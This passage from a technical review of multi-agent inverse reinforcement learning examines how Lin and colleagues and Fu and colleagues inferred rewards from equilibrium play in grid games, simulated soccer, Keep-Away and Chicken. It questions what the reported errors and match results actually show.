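| Correlated equilibrium | Σ π(a₁, a₂ \| s) · [Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) − Q₁(s, a′₁, a₂)] ≥ 0 with Q₁ = D r₁, summed over a₂, for every s, a₁ and a′₁, and likewise for agent 2 |

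A fifth inferrer, for adversarial equilibrium, was for a simulated soccer game instead.

Because the condition for centralized control contains only the sum r₁ + r₂, Lin and colleagues leave its division between the agents to a Gaussian prior. Before seeing the behavior, the researcher chooses a mean μᵢ and a covariance for each agent's rewards, and the inferrer returns the rewards that satisfy the condition and lie closest to the means, measured in units of the prior's uncertainty. For a single entry whose total must be S, with prior variances σ₁² and σ₂², the closest choice is

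r₁ = μ₁ + σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) · (S − μ₁ − μ₂),

and r₂ is the rest. With equal variances, r₁ − r₂ = μ₁ − μ₂. The difference between the two agents' rewards is then exactly the difference that the researcher assumed at the start.

Suppose the two agents' rewards add up to 1 for the step that takes A home. Prior means of 0 for both agents give each of them half a point. Means of 1 for A and 0 for B give the whole point to A, and the reverse gives it to B, who would then be rewarded for A's arrival. All three divisions produce the same cooperative behavior.

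The prior can determine more than the division. If the prior means satisfy the conditions, the inferrer returns them unchanged, because no other rewards are closer to the means. The true rewards always satisfy the conditions of the concept that produced the behavior, so an inferrer that assumes the same concept and has a prior centered on the true rewards would have zero error without learning anything from the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues put knowledge of the game into their priors for the cooperative and coordination inferrers. They assumed, for instance, that most rewards are zero, that rewards depend only on whether an agent gets home, and that one agent's position has little or no effect on the other's reward.

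The correlated and Nash inferrers use no Gaussian prior. They choose among the rewards that fit by solving a linear program with the objective

maximize Σ [V(s) − k (y(s) − V(s))] − β (‖r₁‖₁ + ‖r₂‖₁),

where the sum runs over the states and V(s) is the agents' total value. The term y(s) is an upper bound on that total, and it also bounds what the agents could get by choosing any joint action in s and then returning to the observed policy. The last term adds up the absolute values of all the rewards and so favors rewards with few non-zero entries. The researcher sets the weights k and β, and can add further terms that reflect what is known about the game.

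This objective replaces a comparison with the other equilibria, which nobody has observed. Lin and colleagues prove a theorem that, for given rewards, compares the highest-total correlated equilibrium with other correlated equilibria by their distance from cooperative play. Their program instead holds the equilibrium fixed and varies the rewards. The theorem therefore motivates the objective, which they call a heuristic, but does not guarantee that the observed policy has the highest total under the rewards that the program returns.

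The program also needs a limit on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the objective and violates none of the conditions, so without a limit the best solution is either zero or infinitely large. As in the Chicken example, the researcher supplies this limit, and it partly determines the inferred rewards.

### The two older methods

The first baseline comes from Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*. They assume that the policies are known and form a Nash equilibrium, and they show that the problem then splits into a separate one for each agent, much like the single-agent problem. They treat cooperating agents as the special case in which everyone maximizes a common reward. In the version that Lin and colleagues tested, the program for agent 1 is

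maximize Σ min [V₁(s) − Q̄₁(s, a₁)] − β ‖r₁‖₁,

subject to the Nash conditions for agent 1. The sum again runs over states. In each state the program takes the smallest margin by which the observed policy beats a single action a₁, and it looks for rewards that make these margins large.

Lin and colleagues' printed objective takes the smallest margin over all actions, but they can't have run it that way. In an exact equilibrium, every action the agent uses does as well as the policy, so the smallest margin would always be 0. Only the penalty would be left, and the best reward would be zero everywhere. The minimum presumably covers only unused actions. Even then, a state in which the agent mixes over all its actions contributes nothing to the objective.

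The second baseline assumes a passive environment and infers only B's reward, using a Gaussian prior. The true reward has an entry for every joint action, so Lin and colleagues copy each entry of the inferred reward across all of A's possible actions to compare the two.

### The reward errors

After rescaling each recovered reward to run from 0 to 1, Lin and colleagues compute

error = ½ (√(‖r_A^rec − r_A‖₂ / n_A) + √(‖r_B^rec − r_B‖₂ / n_B)),

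where r^rec is the rescaled recovered reward, ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared differences, and n is the number of entries. They call it a normalized root mean squared error, but a root mean squared error would have the square of ‖·‖₂ in it.

The missing square is almost certainly a misprint. The true and rescaled rewards both lie between 0 and 1, so no entry can be wrong by more than 1, and ‖·‖₂ is at most √n. Each half of the printed formula is then at most √(√n / n) = n^(−1/4). The largest reported error, 0.409, would therefore be possible only if the reward list had at most 35 entries. With four moves per agent there are 16 joint actions, so 35 entries would cover only two states, far too few for two agents on a board. With the square restored, the reported errors are plausible. An error of 0.1, for example, could mean that 1% of the entries are wrong by 1 and the rest are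 exact.

| Demonstrations | Board | Matching inferrer | Passive environment | Decentralized Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized control | 1 | 0.00150 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Centralized control | 2 | 0.000227 | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 1 | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 2 | 0.026 | 0.319 | 0.083 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 1 | 0.00130 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
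| Correlated equilibrium | 2 | 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.311 | 0.083 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.103 |

The matching inferrer has the lowest error in every row. Its errors range from 0 to 0.026, compared with 0.083 to 0.106 for the decentralized Nash baseline and 0.060 to 0.409 for the passive-environment baseline. In the abstract of the dissertation *Machine Learning Approaches to Multi-Agent Inverse Learning Problems*, first author Lin concludes that the new algorithms recover rewards comparable to the true ones and perform better than the older methods.

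That is a fair description of the results, but it doesn't show that matching the solution concept produced them. Lin and colleagues ran each new inferrer only on demonstrations from the solution concept it assumes, so on each board they tested four of the sixteen possible pairings of the four new inferrers with the four kinds of demonstration. Only the two baselines ran on all four kinds.

### What the decentralized Nash baseline reveals

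The decentralized Nash baseline has about the same error on Nash and cooperative demonstrations. On the first board its error is 0.104 on both, and on the second it is 0.103 on Nash demonstrations and 0.106 on cooperative ones. This suggests that a wrong solution concept is not the main source of error, because if it were, the baseline should do well on Nash demonstrations and badly on cooperative ones.

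In the waiting example, A waits for B under centralized control. With the true rewards, this violates the Nash conditions because A would gain by going home, so the Nash baseline cannot recover the true rewards in such a state. One would therefore expect the baseline to do worse on the cooperative data than on Nash demonstrations, where the true rewards satisfy all its conditions. But its error is about as large on the Nash demonstrations, so its other errors hide any additional error from assuming the wrong solution concept on the cooperative data.

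The researcher couldn't detect this misspecification from the fit either, because a Nash inferrer can always fit cooperative behavior by giving each agent the group's total as its own reward. If no joint action raises the total, no agent can raise it by deviating alone.

The Nash rows allow an even more direct comparison, because all three inferrers received the same behavior. The new Nash inferrer and the decentralized baseline impose the same Nash conditions on the rewards, yet their errors are 0 and about 0.104, respectively. The passive-environment baseline also reduces to the Nash condition when the behavior is an exact equilibrium, although its reward cannot depend on A's action. Its error is 0.271 on the first board and 0.283 on the second. So three methods with essentially the same equilibrium condition cover much of the range of errors in the whole table.

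The exact zeros are further evidence for this. Freihaut and Ramponi stress that a single Nash equilibrium can correspond to many reward structures, so the Nash conditions alone could not have singled out the true value of every entry on both boards. The objective, the penalty and the knowledge built into them must also have helped determine those values.

### The same conditions with different tie-breaking rules

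A smaller game shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor with two cells, "far" and "near", and the other agent's actions make no difference. From far it can step to near or wait. From near it can step home, which ends the game, or wait. The true reward is 1 for stepping home and 0 for everything else, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent always moves toward home.

Write h for the reward for stepping home, f for the step from far to near, and w₁ and w₂ for waiting in the near and far cells. The value of being near is h, and the value of being far is f + 0.9h. For the observed behavior to be optimal, waiting must not pay:

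0.1h − w₁ ≥ 0 and 0.1f + 0.09h − w₂ ≥ 0.

Many rewards satisfy both inequalities, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. A rule that favors large total values, as in the new Nash inferrer, maximizes 1.9h + f minus the penalty. The y(s) term has no effect here. A rule that favors large margins, as in the decentralized baseline, maximizes 0.19h + 0.1f − w₁ − w₂ minus the penalty. The next table shows each rule's result, rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

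| Tie-breaking rule | Allowed rewards | Penalty weight β | Step home | Step to near | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large total value | −1 to 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large total value | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large margins | −1 to 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large margins | 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The behavior and the equilibrium condition are the same in every case. The total-value rule recovers the true reward exactly with one penalty weight but not with another. The margin rule gives waiting the lowest reward the researcher allows, because that widens the margins. Rescaling then changes the reward for the step to near from 0, which is correct, to 0.5. No penalty weight fixes this when rewards can range from −1 to 1. If the researcher knows that rewards are never negative, the margin rule also recovers the true reward.

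On the grid boards, the true rewards are also mostly zero and never negative, which suits a rule that favors sparse rewards with a large total. In a game where agents mostly avoid penalties, the same rule might infer rewards poorly even with the right solution concept.

### The other errors in the table

The passive-environment baseline's error varies more across the four kinds of demonstrations, but it is not consistently lower when the baseline's assumption holds. In an exact Nash equilibrium, B makes a best response to a fixed opponent, as the baseline assumes, yet the error is at least 0.271. The error is only about 0.06 under centralized control, where B may sacrifice its own payoff, which the baseline cannot represent.

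Its largest errors come from the coordination demonstrations, partly because of the reward format. Under the coordination rule, B's reward for stepping home is 1 if A steps home at the same time and 0 otherwise. A reward that depends only on the state and B's own action must give both cases the same value. These demonstrations also come from a game with different true rewards, so their errors are not directly comparable with the others.

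The same rule may explain why the coordination inferrer, with an error of 0.026, is the least accurate of the matching inferrers. If its prior was that one agent's position hardly affects the other's reward, it described the original game well but not the game in which both agents must arrive together.

The small gap between the correlated and Nash inferrers may have nothing to do with correlation. Lin and colleagues define the averaging matrix B with the product of the agents' separate action probabilities, which is correct for a correlated equilibrium only if the agents act independently in each state. If they do, the same rewards satisfy the correlated and Nash conditions, and both inferrers use nearly the same objective. The error of 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the second board is the size that a numerical solver leaves. The 0.0013 on the first board would then have to have another cause, such as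 the penalty weights or a different policy in the demonstrations.

### Playing with the recovered rewards

Lin and colleagues also tested how useful the recovered rewards are, but only for centralized control. They computed a policy for B from each of the three rewards and paired it with A's original policy. They scored each pairing by the squared difference between the agents' total value and the highest possible total, averaged over states, so a lower score is better.

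| Reward used to train B | Board 1 | Board 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching cooperative inferrer | 0.099 | 0.00025 |
| Passive environment | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| Decentralized Nash | 0.197 | 0.202 |

The cooperative inferrer again does best, but on the first board its loss in total value is only half that of the decentralized Nash baseline, whereas its reward error was about 70 times lower. That loss is about 0.31 (the square root of 0.099), which is substantial in a game where getting home is worth 1.

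One plausible reason is equilibrium selection. Two agents can often coordinate in several equally good ways, so even with nearly perfect rewards, B may compute a policy that doesn't fit the one A is following. The second board shows no such problem. Lin and colleagues report no test that would separate this explanation from others, such as measuring how B does with the true rewards.

On the first board, the passive-environment reward has a lower reward error than the other baseline (0.061 against 0.104) but leads to a larger loss in value. On the second board, it is better on both measures. Rewards with lower error are therefore not reliably more useful, even within one set of demonstrations.

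### The authors' explanations and a test with missing states

Lin and colleagues give three reasons for their low errors. The tests contained no noise, the demonstrations came from a Q-learning algorithm built on the same solution concept as the inferrer, and the inferrers had strong prior information about the game. The first two mean that the true rewards satisfy the inferrer's conditions almost exactly. That makes a low error possible, but it doesn't distinguish the true rewards from others that satisfy the same conditions. Strong prior information can distinguish them, which is consistent with the Nash rows.

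The first version of the paper lists the need for a complete policy as a limitation, since a researcher may not be able to watch a game long enough to see what the agents do in every state. In the journal version, Lin and colleagues tested inference with some states missing, and the errors ranged from 0 to 0.117. The largest error is higher than any error of the decentralized Nash baseline with the full policy, so incomplete data can erase the whole advantage shown in the main table. An error of 0 means the inferrer did not need the missing behavior, probably because the prior or the objective filled the gap.

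### How a later review read the results

Bergerson's *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reviews methods for inferring rewards from imperfect agents and compares the solution concepts those methods use. It reprints the errors for the correlated and Nash demonstrations but omits those for the other two kinds. Bergerson concludes that the correlated and Nash inferrers achieve "equivalent accuracy", repeats the three explanations as possible reasons, and calls for more research comparing the two concepts.

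The caution is right, but "equivalent accuracy" implies a comparison that was not made. Each inferrer worked on a different set of demonstrations, of the kind that suited it, so equal scores would not rule out a large loss when either assumption is wrong. The reprinted part also omits the cooperative rows, so readers of the review cannot see that the decentralized Nash baseline errs as much on Nash behavior as on cooperative behavior.

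In the general conclusion, Bergerson nevertheless favors generalizations of Nash equilibrium, including correlated equilibrium, as better models of human behavior. The grid results don't support that view, because the demonstrations came from algorithms that computed equilibria exactly rather than from human players, and the Nash inferrer's errors were, if anything, slightly lower.

Bergerson also points out that a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium with the highest total is generally very hard computationally. The difference matters when a researcher has to solve a game, either to generate demonstrations or to reoptimize a policy for the inferred rewards. It has little effect on the inference itself, because the policy is already known and both inferrers only have to solve a linear program.

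## Simulated soccer: matches between agents trained on rival rewards

Lin and his co-authors scored the grid games mainly by the numerical error of each inferred reward. For a small soccer game, they instead gave two agents rewards inferred by different methods, let each agent plan with its own reward, and counted the wins. Agents whose rewards came from methods that model the opponent mostly beat the others. But every method in these experiments makes an assumption that is true of the demonstrations, so the matches mostly compare how much correct information each method uses.

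### The field and the demonstrations

The field has four rows of five squares, numbered 1 to 20 from the top left. Two players, A and B, act at the same time, and each moves one square or stands still. A scores by carrying the ball into square 6 or 11 on the left edge, and B by carrying it into square 10 or 15 on the right edge. If both players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability β, which is 0.6 in the demonstrations. After a goal, the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. There are 20 · 20 · 2 = 800 states, one for each combination of A's position, B's position and who has the ball.

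A second version adds a shot, which the player with the ball can take from anywhere. For A, the chance of scoring falls from 1 on the goal squares to 0 in the two corners farthest from them. There are still 800 states, but the reward now depends on actions too.

The game is zero-sum, so B's reward is always the negative of A's. Both players use minimax strategies, which guarantee each of them the most it can get against the worst possible opponent. Such a pair of strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, computed the demonstrations from a theorem by Shapley, which guarantees a joint policy that satisfies

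V(s) = max min Σ π_A(a_A | s) π_B(a_B | s) Q(s, a_A, a_B)

in every state, where A chooses π_A to maximize the sum and B chooses π_B to minimize it. An iterative method starts with a guess for V, solves the resulting payoff table in each state, puts the solutions back into V and repeats until the values settle. The inferrers then receive the complete policies.

### Zero-sum against single-agent inference

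In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) asked whether single-agent inference under the passive-environment assumption can recover A's reward, because if it could, there would be little reason to develop multi-agent methods.

In the notation of the grid games, the zero-sum inferrer requires

(B_a_A − B) D r ≤ 0 and (B_a_B − B) D r ≥ 0

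for every action a_A and a_B, where r is A's reward. Under the first condition, A cannot gain by switching to another action. Under the second, B cannot reduce A's payoff by switching. The single-agent inferrer keeps only the first condition, and both inferrers return the reward closest to the mean of a Gaussian prior.

A's minimax strategy is a best response to B's, so the single-agent inferrer assumes nothing false about A, but it ignores the evidence in B's behavior. The zero-sum inferrer can use that evidence because it is given that B's reward is the negative of A's, which is a fact about the payoffs rather than a solution concept.

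The single-agent reward also has the same narrow format as in the grid games, and it averages over whatever B did in the demonstrations. Suppose B has the ball in a square where half its shots succeed, and always shoots there. A's average reward in that state is −0.5, and the single-agent format gives A that reward even if B later dribbles instead. B may well act differently when the rules change, because a player's strategy in a zero-sum game depends on the opponent's strategy as well as on the player's own rewards (Liao, 2025).

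The version without the shot should avoid the format problem, since its rewards are one number per state. Both inference methods used the same prior, with a mean of 0.8 for A when A has the ball and −0.8 when B has it. Lin and colleagues plotted the results and found the zero-sum estimates substantially closer to the true rewards. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, but they report no error values or matches for it.

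They ran the matches on the version with the shot, using three prior means:

- The weak mean is the one just described.
- The medium mean gives A 1 point for having the ball anywhere on the left edge, −1 when B has it anywhere on the right edge, and 0.5 for any shot by A.
- The strong mean is the same, except that only the true goal squares earn the 1 or −1 point.

All three came with a "strong covariance", which encodes that the success of a shot depends only on where the shooter stands and that all other actions in a state earn the same reward. If this holds for both players, tens of thousands of reward entries reduce to about 840 separate numbers: 20 shot values for each player and one value for each state.

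Each agent computed a minimax policy from its own reward, and the two played 5,000 rounds in each setting. The table shows the percentage of decided games that the agent with the zero-sum reward won.

| Prior mean | β = 0 | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 77.1 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Strong | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The zero-sum reward wins in every setting, but the margin depends heavily on the prior. Oddly, the single-agent reward does best with the medium prior mean and never wins with the strong one, even though the strong mean is closer to the truth. The paper does not explain why.

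Lin and colleagues suggest that single-agent inference fails because it treats the opponent as passive, has trouble with mixed strategies and misses information about the equilibrium. The results in the first column suggest a simpler failure. At β = 0, nobody can take the ball away, so a player who has it can walk to the goal unopposed. The agent with the single-agent reward still never scored under the weak and strong means. It had not learned from its reward where to take the ball, so it failed even when it did not have to outwit an opponent.

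### Why matches rather than numerical error

In the zero-sum paper, Lin and colleagues measured the numerical error and playing strength of the same inferred rewards. They combined the three means with the strong covariance and with a weak one that treats all reward entries as independent. For each combination, an agent with the inferred reward played 10,000 rounds against an agent with the true reward. The table shows the root mean squared error of the inferred shot probabilities and the share of decided games won at β = 0.4.

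| Prior mean | Covariance | Shot error | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.454 | 0% |
| Medium | Weak | 0.217 | 37.6% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.206 | 37.6% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Medium | Strong | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.026 | 49.2% |

An agent with the true reward won 50% of its matches, and an agent that acted at random won 22.8%. Cutting the error from 0.067 to 0.026 therefore makes no visible difference to play, while raising it from 0.217 to 0.454 turns a respectable opponent into one that does worse than random.

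One reason is that some errors concern actions a good player would never take. At β = 0.2, a player can dribble to the goal with probability at least 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it never shoots from squares where a shot succeeds 30% or 10% of the time. The demonstrations therefore contain almost no information about those shots, so their inferred values come mostly from the prior. Errors in these values don't affect play as long as dribbling remains better.

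Other errors ruin the agent's whole plan. The weak mean gives a player points for every step with the ball, so the player has little reason to score, because chance decides who gets the ball after a goal. That may be why the agent with the weakest prior never won a game, though the paper does not trace its moves. An average over all reward entries cannot distinguish this kind of error from a harmless one. In the later paper on general-sum games, Lin and colleagues cite these results as their reason for judging the soccer rewards by matches.

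Match results also depend on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against a minimax opponent, who picks each action a third of the time, but loses every round to anyone who notices the habit. Breaking even with a minimax player therefore does not prove that an agent plays well. Martin and Sandholm, in *Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation*, use a stricter test for zero-sum games. They measure how much worse a policy does than the best available one when the opponent responds optimally to each under the true rewards.

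Martin and Sandholm also question planning with only the most probable reward, which is what Lin and his co-authors do. Suppose there is a 60% chance that two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and a 40% chance that they have rewards of 0 and 2. The first action is better under the most probable rewards, but its average reward is 0.6, while the second's is 0.8. In every environment they tested, a policy that took many plausible games into account outperformed one based on the most probable game. Some of the losses in the soccer matches may therefore come from reducing the evidence to a single reward.

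### The 2019 matches

In the 2019 experiment, Lin and colleagues no longer assumed that the researcher knows the game is zero-sum. They instead inferred the reward by assuming an adversarial equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which a player is never hurt when the other changes strategy. The demonstrations still came from minimax play at β = 0.6. They trained an agent on the inferred reward and had it play agents trained on four other rewards: the true one, the zero-sum one, the one from the decentralized Nash baseline of the grid games, and the single-agent one.

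The soccer experiments used the same six kinds of prior, but with the weak mean at 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.8 and −0.8. The agents played 5,000 rounds at each of three exchange rates. The table gives the percentage of rounds the adversarial agent won and lost at β = 0.4. The rest were ties.

| Prior mean, covariance | True | Zero-sum | Decentralized Nash | Single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, weak | 0 / 32.4 | 0 / 2.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
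| Weak, strong | 20.4 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 28.9 | 27.1 / 0 | 25.1 / 0 |
| Medium, weak | 4.6 / 30.1 | 0 / 0 | 6.0 / 0 | 5.5 / 0 |
| Medium, strong | 24.9 / 24.9 | 24.9 / 25.1 | 25.3 / 0 | 28.5 / 10.1 |
| Strong, weak | 14.9 / 30.5 | 11.2 / 10.6 | 14.0 / 0 | 14.2 / 0 |
| Strong, strong | 25.3 / 24.8 | 25.3 / 25.1 | 24.9 / 0 | 25.8 / 0 |

Against agents trained on the true reward, agents trained on the adversarial reward win no matches and lose 32% under the weakest prior, but reach parity under the strongest. The solution concept is the same in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from the prior. The prior's covariance matters more than its mean, since the weak mean with the strong covariance does better than the strong mean with the weak covariance. Lin and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

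The other exchange rates mostly repeat the pattern, but at β = 0 the agent with the true reward wins about 50% of rounds whatever prior its opponent has, as expected if it scores whenever it starts with the ball. The β = 0 matches therefore test whether an agent can find the goal but provide little evidence of how it deals with an opponent.

### Which differences come from the solution concept

The decentralized Nash agent won no rounds in any of the 18 settings. This baseline uses a penalty on non-zero rewards instead of a Gaussian prior, so, as described, it produces only one reward. The six rows at each exchange rate therefore test the same agent and are not separate failures. The agent also failed to score at β = 0, where no opponent could stop it.

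The Nash conditions cannot explain the baseline's weaker results, because the minimax demonstrations satisfy them and the adversarial inferrer imposes them too. The adversarial inferrer adds further conditions, and its prior includes information about shots and possession that the baseline does not receive. In the row with the least prior information, neither agent scored at any of the three exchange rates, so the adversarial agent did not beat the baseline.

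The comparison with the single-agent reward is fairer, since both inference methods use the same kind of Gaussian prior. The agent trained on the single-agent reward won games only under the medium mean with the strong covariance, as in 2014, and won none under the strongest prior. Even in the case where it won games, the adversarial agent won 68% to 74% of the decided ones. The additional conditions on A's reward probably help here, although the narrower reward format could account for part of the gap.

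The adversarial and zero-sum inferrers should recover the same rewards. The adversarial inferrer imposes the same two conditions on A's reward as the zero-sum inferrer, and it imposes them on B's reward with the signs reversed. No condition contains both rewards, and the objective has a separate term for each, so the problem splits into one for A and one for B. A's problem is the one the zero-sum inferrer solves, so with the same prior for A, both inferrers must return the same reward for A. The prior means for B are the negatives of those for A, so if the covariances match, B's reward is the negative of A's.

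Lin and colleagues prove that the two equilibria coincide when the rewards are zero-sum. They expected the adversarial reward to do no better than the zero-sum one because the zero-sum inferrer has the stronger restriction, but by their formulas the restriction adds nothing here. The two agents were nearly even under the medium and strong means with the strong covariance, as the formulas predict. In the other settings, their results differ by more than chance would explain. With the medium mean and the weak covariance at β = 0, for example, the adversarial agent won 4.1% of rounds and lost 16.9%.

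Something other than the solution concept must have caused these gaps. The two inferrers may have used slightly different covariances, or the solver may have been imprecise. The gap between the papers is even larger, although they describe nearly the same game and prior. With the medium mean and the weak covariance at β = 0.4, the 2014 zero-sum agent won 37.6% of its decided games against the agent trained on the true reward, whereas the 2019 adversarial agent won 13%. Moderate differences in the match results are therefore weak evidence about the inferrers' assumptions.

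### Equilibrium selection in a zero-sum game

Zero-sum games don't have the coordination problem that the grid games had. In a two-player zero-sum game, any minimax strategy for A paired with any minimax strategy for B is an equilibrium, and all these pairs have the same value. So two players who know the true rewards lose nothing by playing strategies from different equilibria.

The guarantee holds only for the reward that the players plan with. If the prior mean violates some of the inferrer's conditions, the closest reward that satisfies them typically makes an action that a player never used exactly as good as those it did use. The planner may then choose the unused action, which could be terrible under the true reward. A reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly could therefore produce a policy that never scores.

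The original model in the zero-sum paper penalized such ties. Lin and colleagues assumed that the players choose at random among all minimax policies, so a reward with many of them makes the observed policy less likely. To make the algorithm tractable, they then assumed that each reward of interest has only one minimax policy, which removed the penalty.

Soccer also cannot distinguish most of the solution concepts from one another. The total payoff is always zero, so every joint policy is optimal under centralized control. A correlated equilibrium gives each player the same payoff as minimax play. If the value of the game to A is v, A can secure at least v by ignoring the recommended actions, and B can likewise secure at least −v. Since the payoffs sum to zero, A gets exactly v and B exactly −v.

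In games such as Chicken, by contrast, an inferrer needs an assumption about equilibrium selection. Lin and colleagues mention two possible assumptions, that players pick an equilibrium at random or that they favor equilibria that are worth more to them. They expect the choice of assumption to affect the inferred rewards, but a zero-sum game cannot show by how much.

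## Rewards that reproduce behavior but describe a different game

In the soccer matches, agents trained on single-agent rewards mostly lost. Fu and colleagues nevertheless base their method on single-agent inference, because it does not require solving a game. In their experiments it often reproduces the demonstrated behavior closely, but the rewards it returns can describe a different game. This error may not show until the opponents or the rules change.

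### One agent at a time

Their method, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction (IESAR), makes the passive-environment assumption for each agent in turn. In a Markov game, the researcher first estimates every agent's policy, for example by cloning, which means training a policy to predict the recorded action from the state. Holding the others at these policies leaves a single-agent problem for agent i, with the reward

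R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the others' actions, and with transition probabilities averaged in the same way. Single-agent inference returns a reward for agent i, and the researcher moves on to the next agent.

For the single-agent step, Fu and colleagues look for reward parameters θ that minimize

max R_θ(π) − R_θ(π^E),

where R_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π, π^E is the demonstrated policy, and the maximum is over all policies π. This is the agent's regret under the inferred reward. A zero reward makes it 0, so the objective alone does not exclude the trivial answer.

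Fu and colleagues' theorems assume that inference and training are utility-matching, meaning that under every reward in the chosen class, a policy trained on the inferred reward earns the same return as the demonstrated policy, to within ε. This assumption excludes a zero reward, because an agent trained on it could adopt any policy. Utility matching makes the demonstrations an ε-equilibrium of the inferred rewards, in which no agent gains more than ε by deviating.

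Fu and colleagues prove a stronger result for one-shot games. If the demonstrations were a δ-equilibrium under the true rewards, the reoptimized policies are a (2Nε + δ)-equilibrium under those rewards. The proof replaces the demonstrated policies with the trained ones, one agent at a time, and each replacement changes a return by at most ε. This argument fails in most Markov games because agents also affect which states the others reach.

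Utility matching is a strong assumption when agents mix their actions. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, a driver goes straight 10% of the time, so the inferred reward must make both actions equally good. Every policy is then optimal, including always going straight, and ordinary training could return any of them. The guarantee holds only if the training method reliably picks the demonstrated mixture.

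Errors in the estimated policies weaken the result further. If each estimate is within a total variation distance c of the true policy (no set of actions differs in probability by more than c), the bound on utility matching grows from ε to

ε + 2 r_max N c / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible reward. With two agents, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, the additional term is 4, in a game where the total return cannot exceed 10. This is a worst case, but it means that the theory promises little for long games.

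Because of the averaging in R̄ᵢ, the inferred reward cannot depend on what the other players do. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players can each choose x or y, and both always choose y. The demonstrations show that each player likes y at least as much as x when the other plays y. The payoffs against an opponent who plays x could have any value, and both players choosing y would still be an equilibrium.

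### Keep-Away: low regret with different returns

The first experiment uses Keep-Away, a pursuit game in which a runner tries to reach a landmark and a blocker tries to push the runner away. The runner's reward rises as it gets closer to the landmark. The blocker's reward is the reverse, plus a term for staying close to the landmark. Both players start at random positions in a square around the landmark and play for 25 steps.

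Fu and colleagues trained the demonstrators on the true rewards to an approximate equilibrium, then compared the reduction with cloning and with multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning (MA-GAIL). In MA-GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the agents' behavior from the demonstrations, and the agents learn behavior that it misclassifies as demonstrations. The reduction's reward networks received both players' actions as input, but inference held the opponent at its demonstrated policy, so the data contained no evidence of how the reward should change if the opponent played differently.

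The table gives means and standard deviations over 10 random seeds. Regret is the larger of the two players' regrets under the true rewards.

| | Maximum regret | Runner's return | Blocker's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.011 ± 0.013 | −3.84 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Cloning | 0.032 ± 0.038 | −3.87 ± 0.14 | −0.03 ± 0.14 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 ± 0.026 | −3.94 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.13 |
| Reduction | 0.067 ± 0.063 | −6.50 ± 1.90 | −0.12 ± 1.66 |
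| Random policies | 41.3 ± 9.07 | −37.5 ± 13.0 | −4.13 ± 15.9 |

Fu and colleagues regard the three methods as roughly equivalent. That is fair for regret, where the methods differ little compared with the 41.3 that random policies score. But the runner's return is 2.66 lower under the reduction than in the demonstrations, a gap more than four times its standard error. The returns also vary far more from seed to seed.

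If the game were zero-sum and the regret figures were accurate, such a gap would be impossible. Each player's return would lie within the maximum regret of the game's value, so the two runners' returns could differ by at most about 0.08. But Keep-Away is not exactly zero-sum because of the blocker's additional term, so the reduction may have led the players to a different equilibrium. The regret estimates could also be too low, since Fu and colleagues obtained them by training each policy further.

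Cloning has the lowest regret of the three methods but infers no reward, so low regret here is not evidence that the method recovered the rewards. Fu and colleagues did not compare the inferred rewards with the true ones, because rescaling and reward shaping make a direct comparison difficult.

### Chicken: the right behavior from the wrong payoffs

Chicken is small enough to inspect the inferred payoffs directly. Fu and colleagues used the version in which a crash costs each driver 10, and demonstrated one pure equilibrium: driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight. They restricted each driver's reward to depend on that driver's own action and fixed its overall size. The reduction returned these payoffs:

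| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

The reoptimized policies match the demonstration exactly and have zero regret in the true game. But the inferred game has no conflict. It rewards driver 1 for swerving and driver 2 for going straight, regardless of what the other does. Fu and colleagues describe it as a cooperative game that merely shares an equilibrium with Chicken.

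The inferred payoffs also don't show which solution concept applies. In the inferred game, the outcome where driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight is the only Nash equilibrium, the only correlated equilibrium, and the choice a central controller would make. A researcher who reoptimized under any of these assumptions would therefore reproduce the data.

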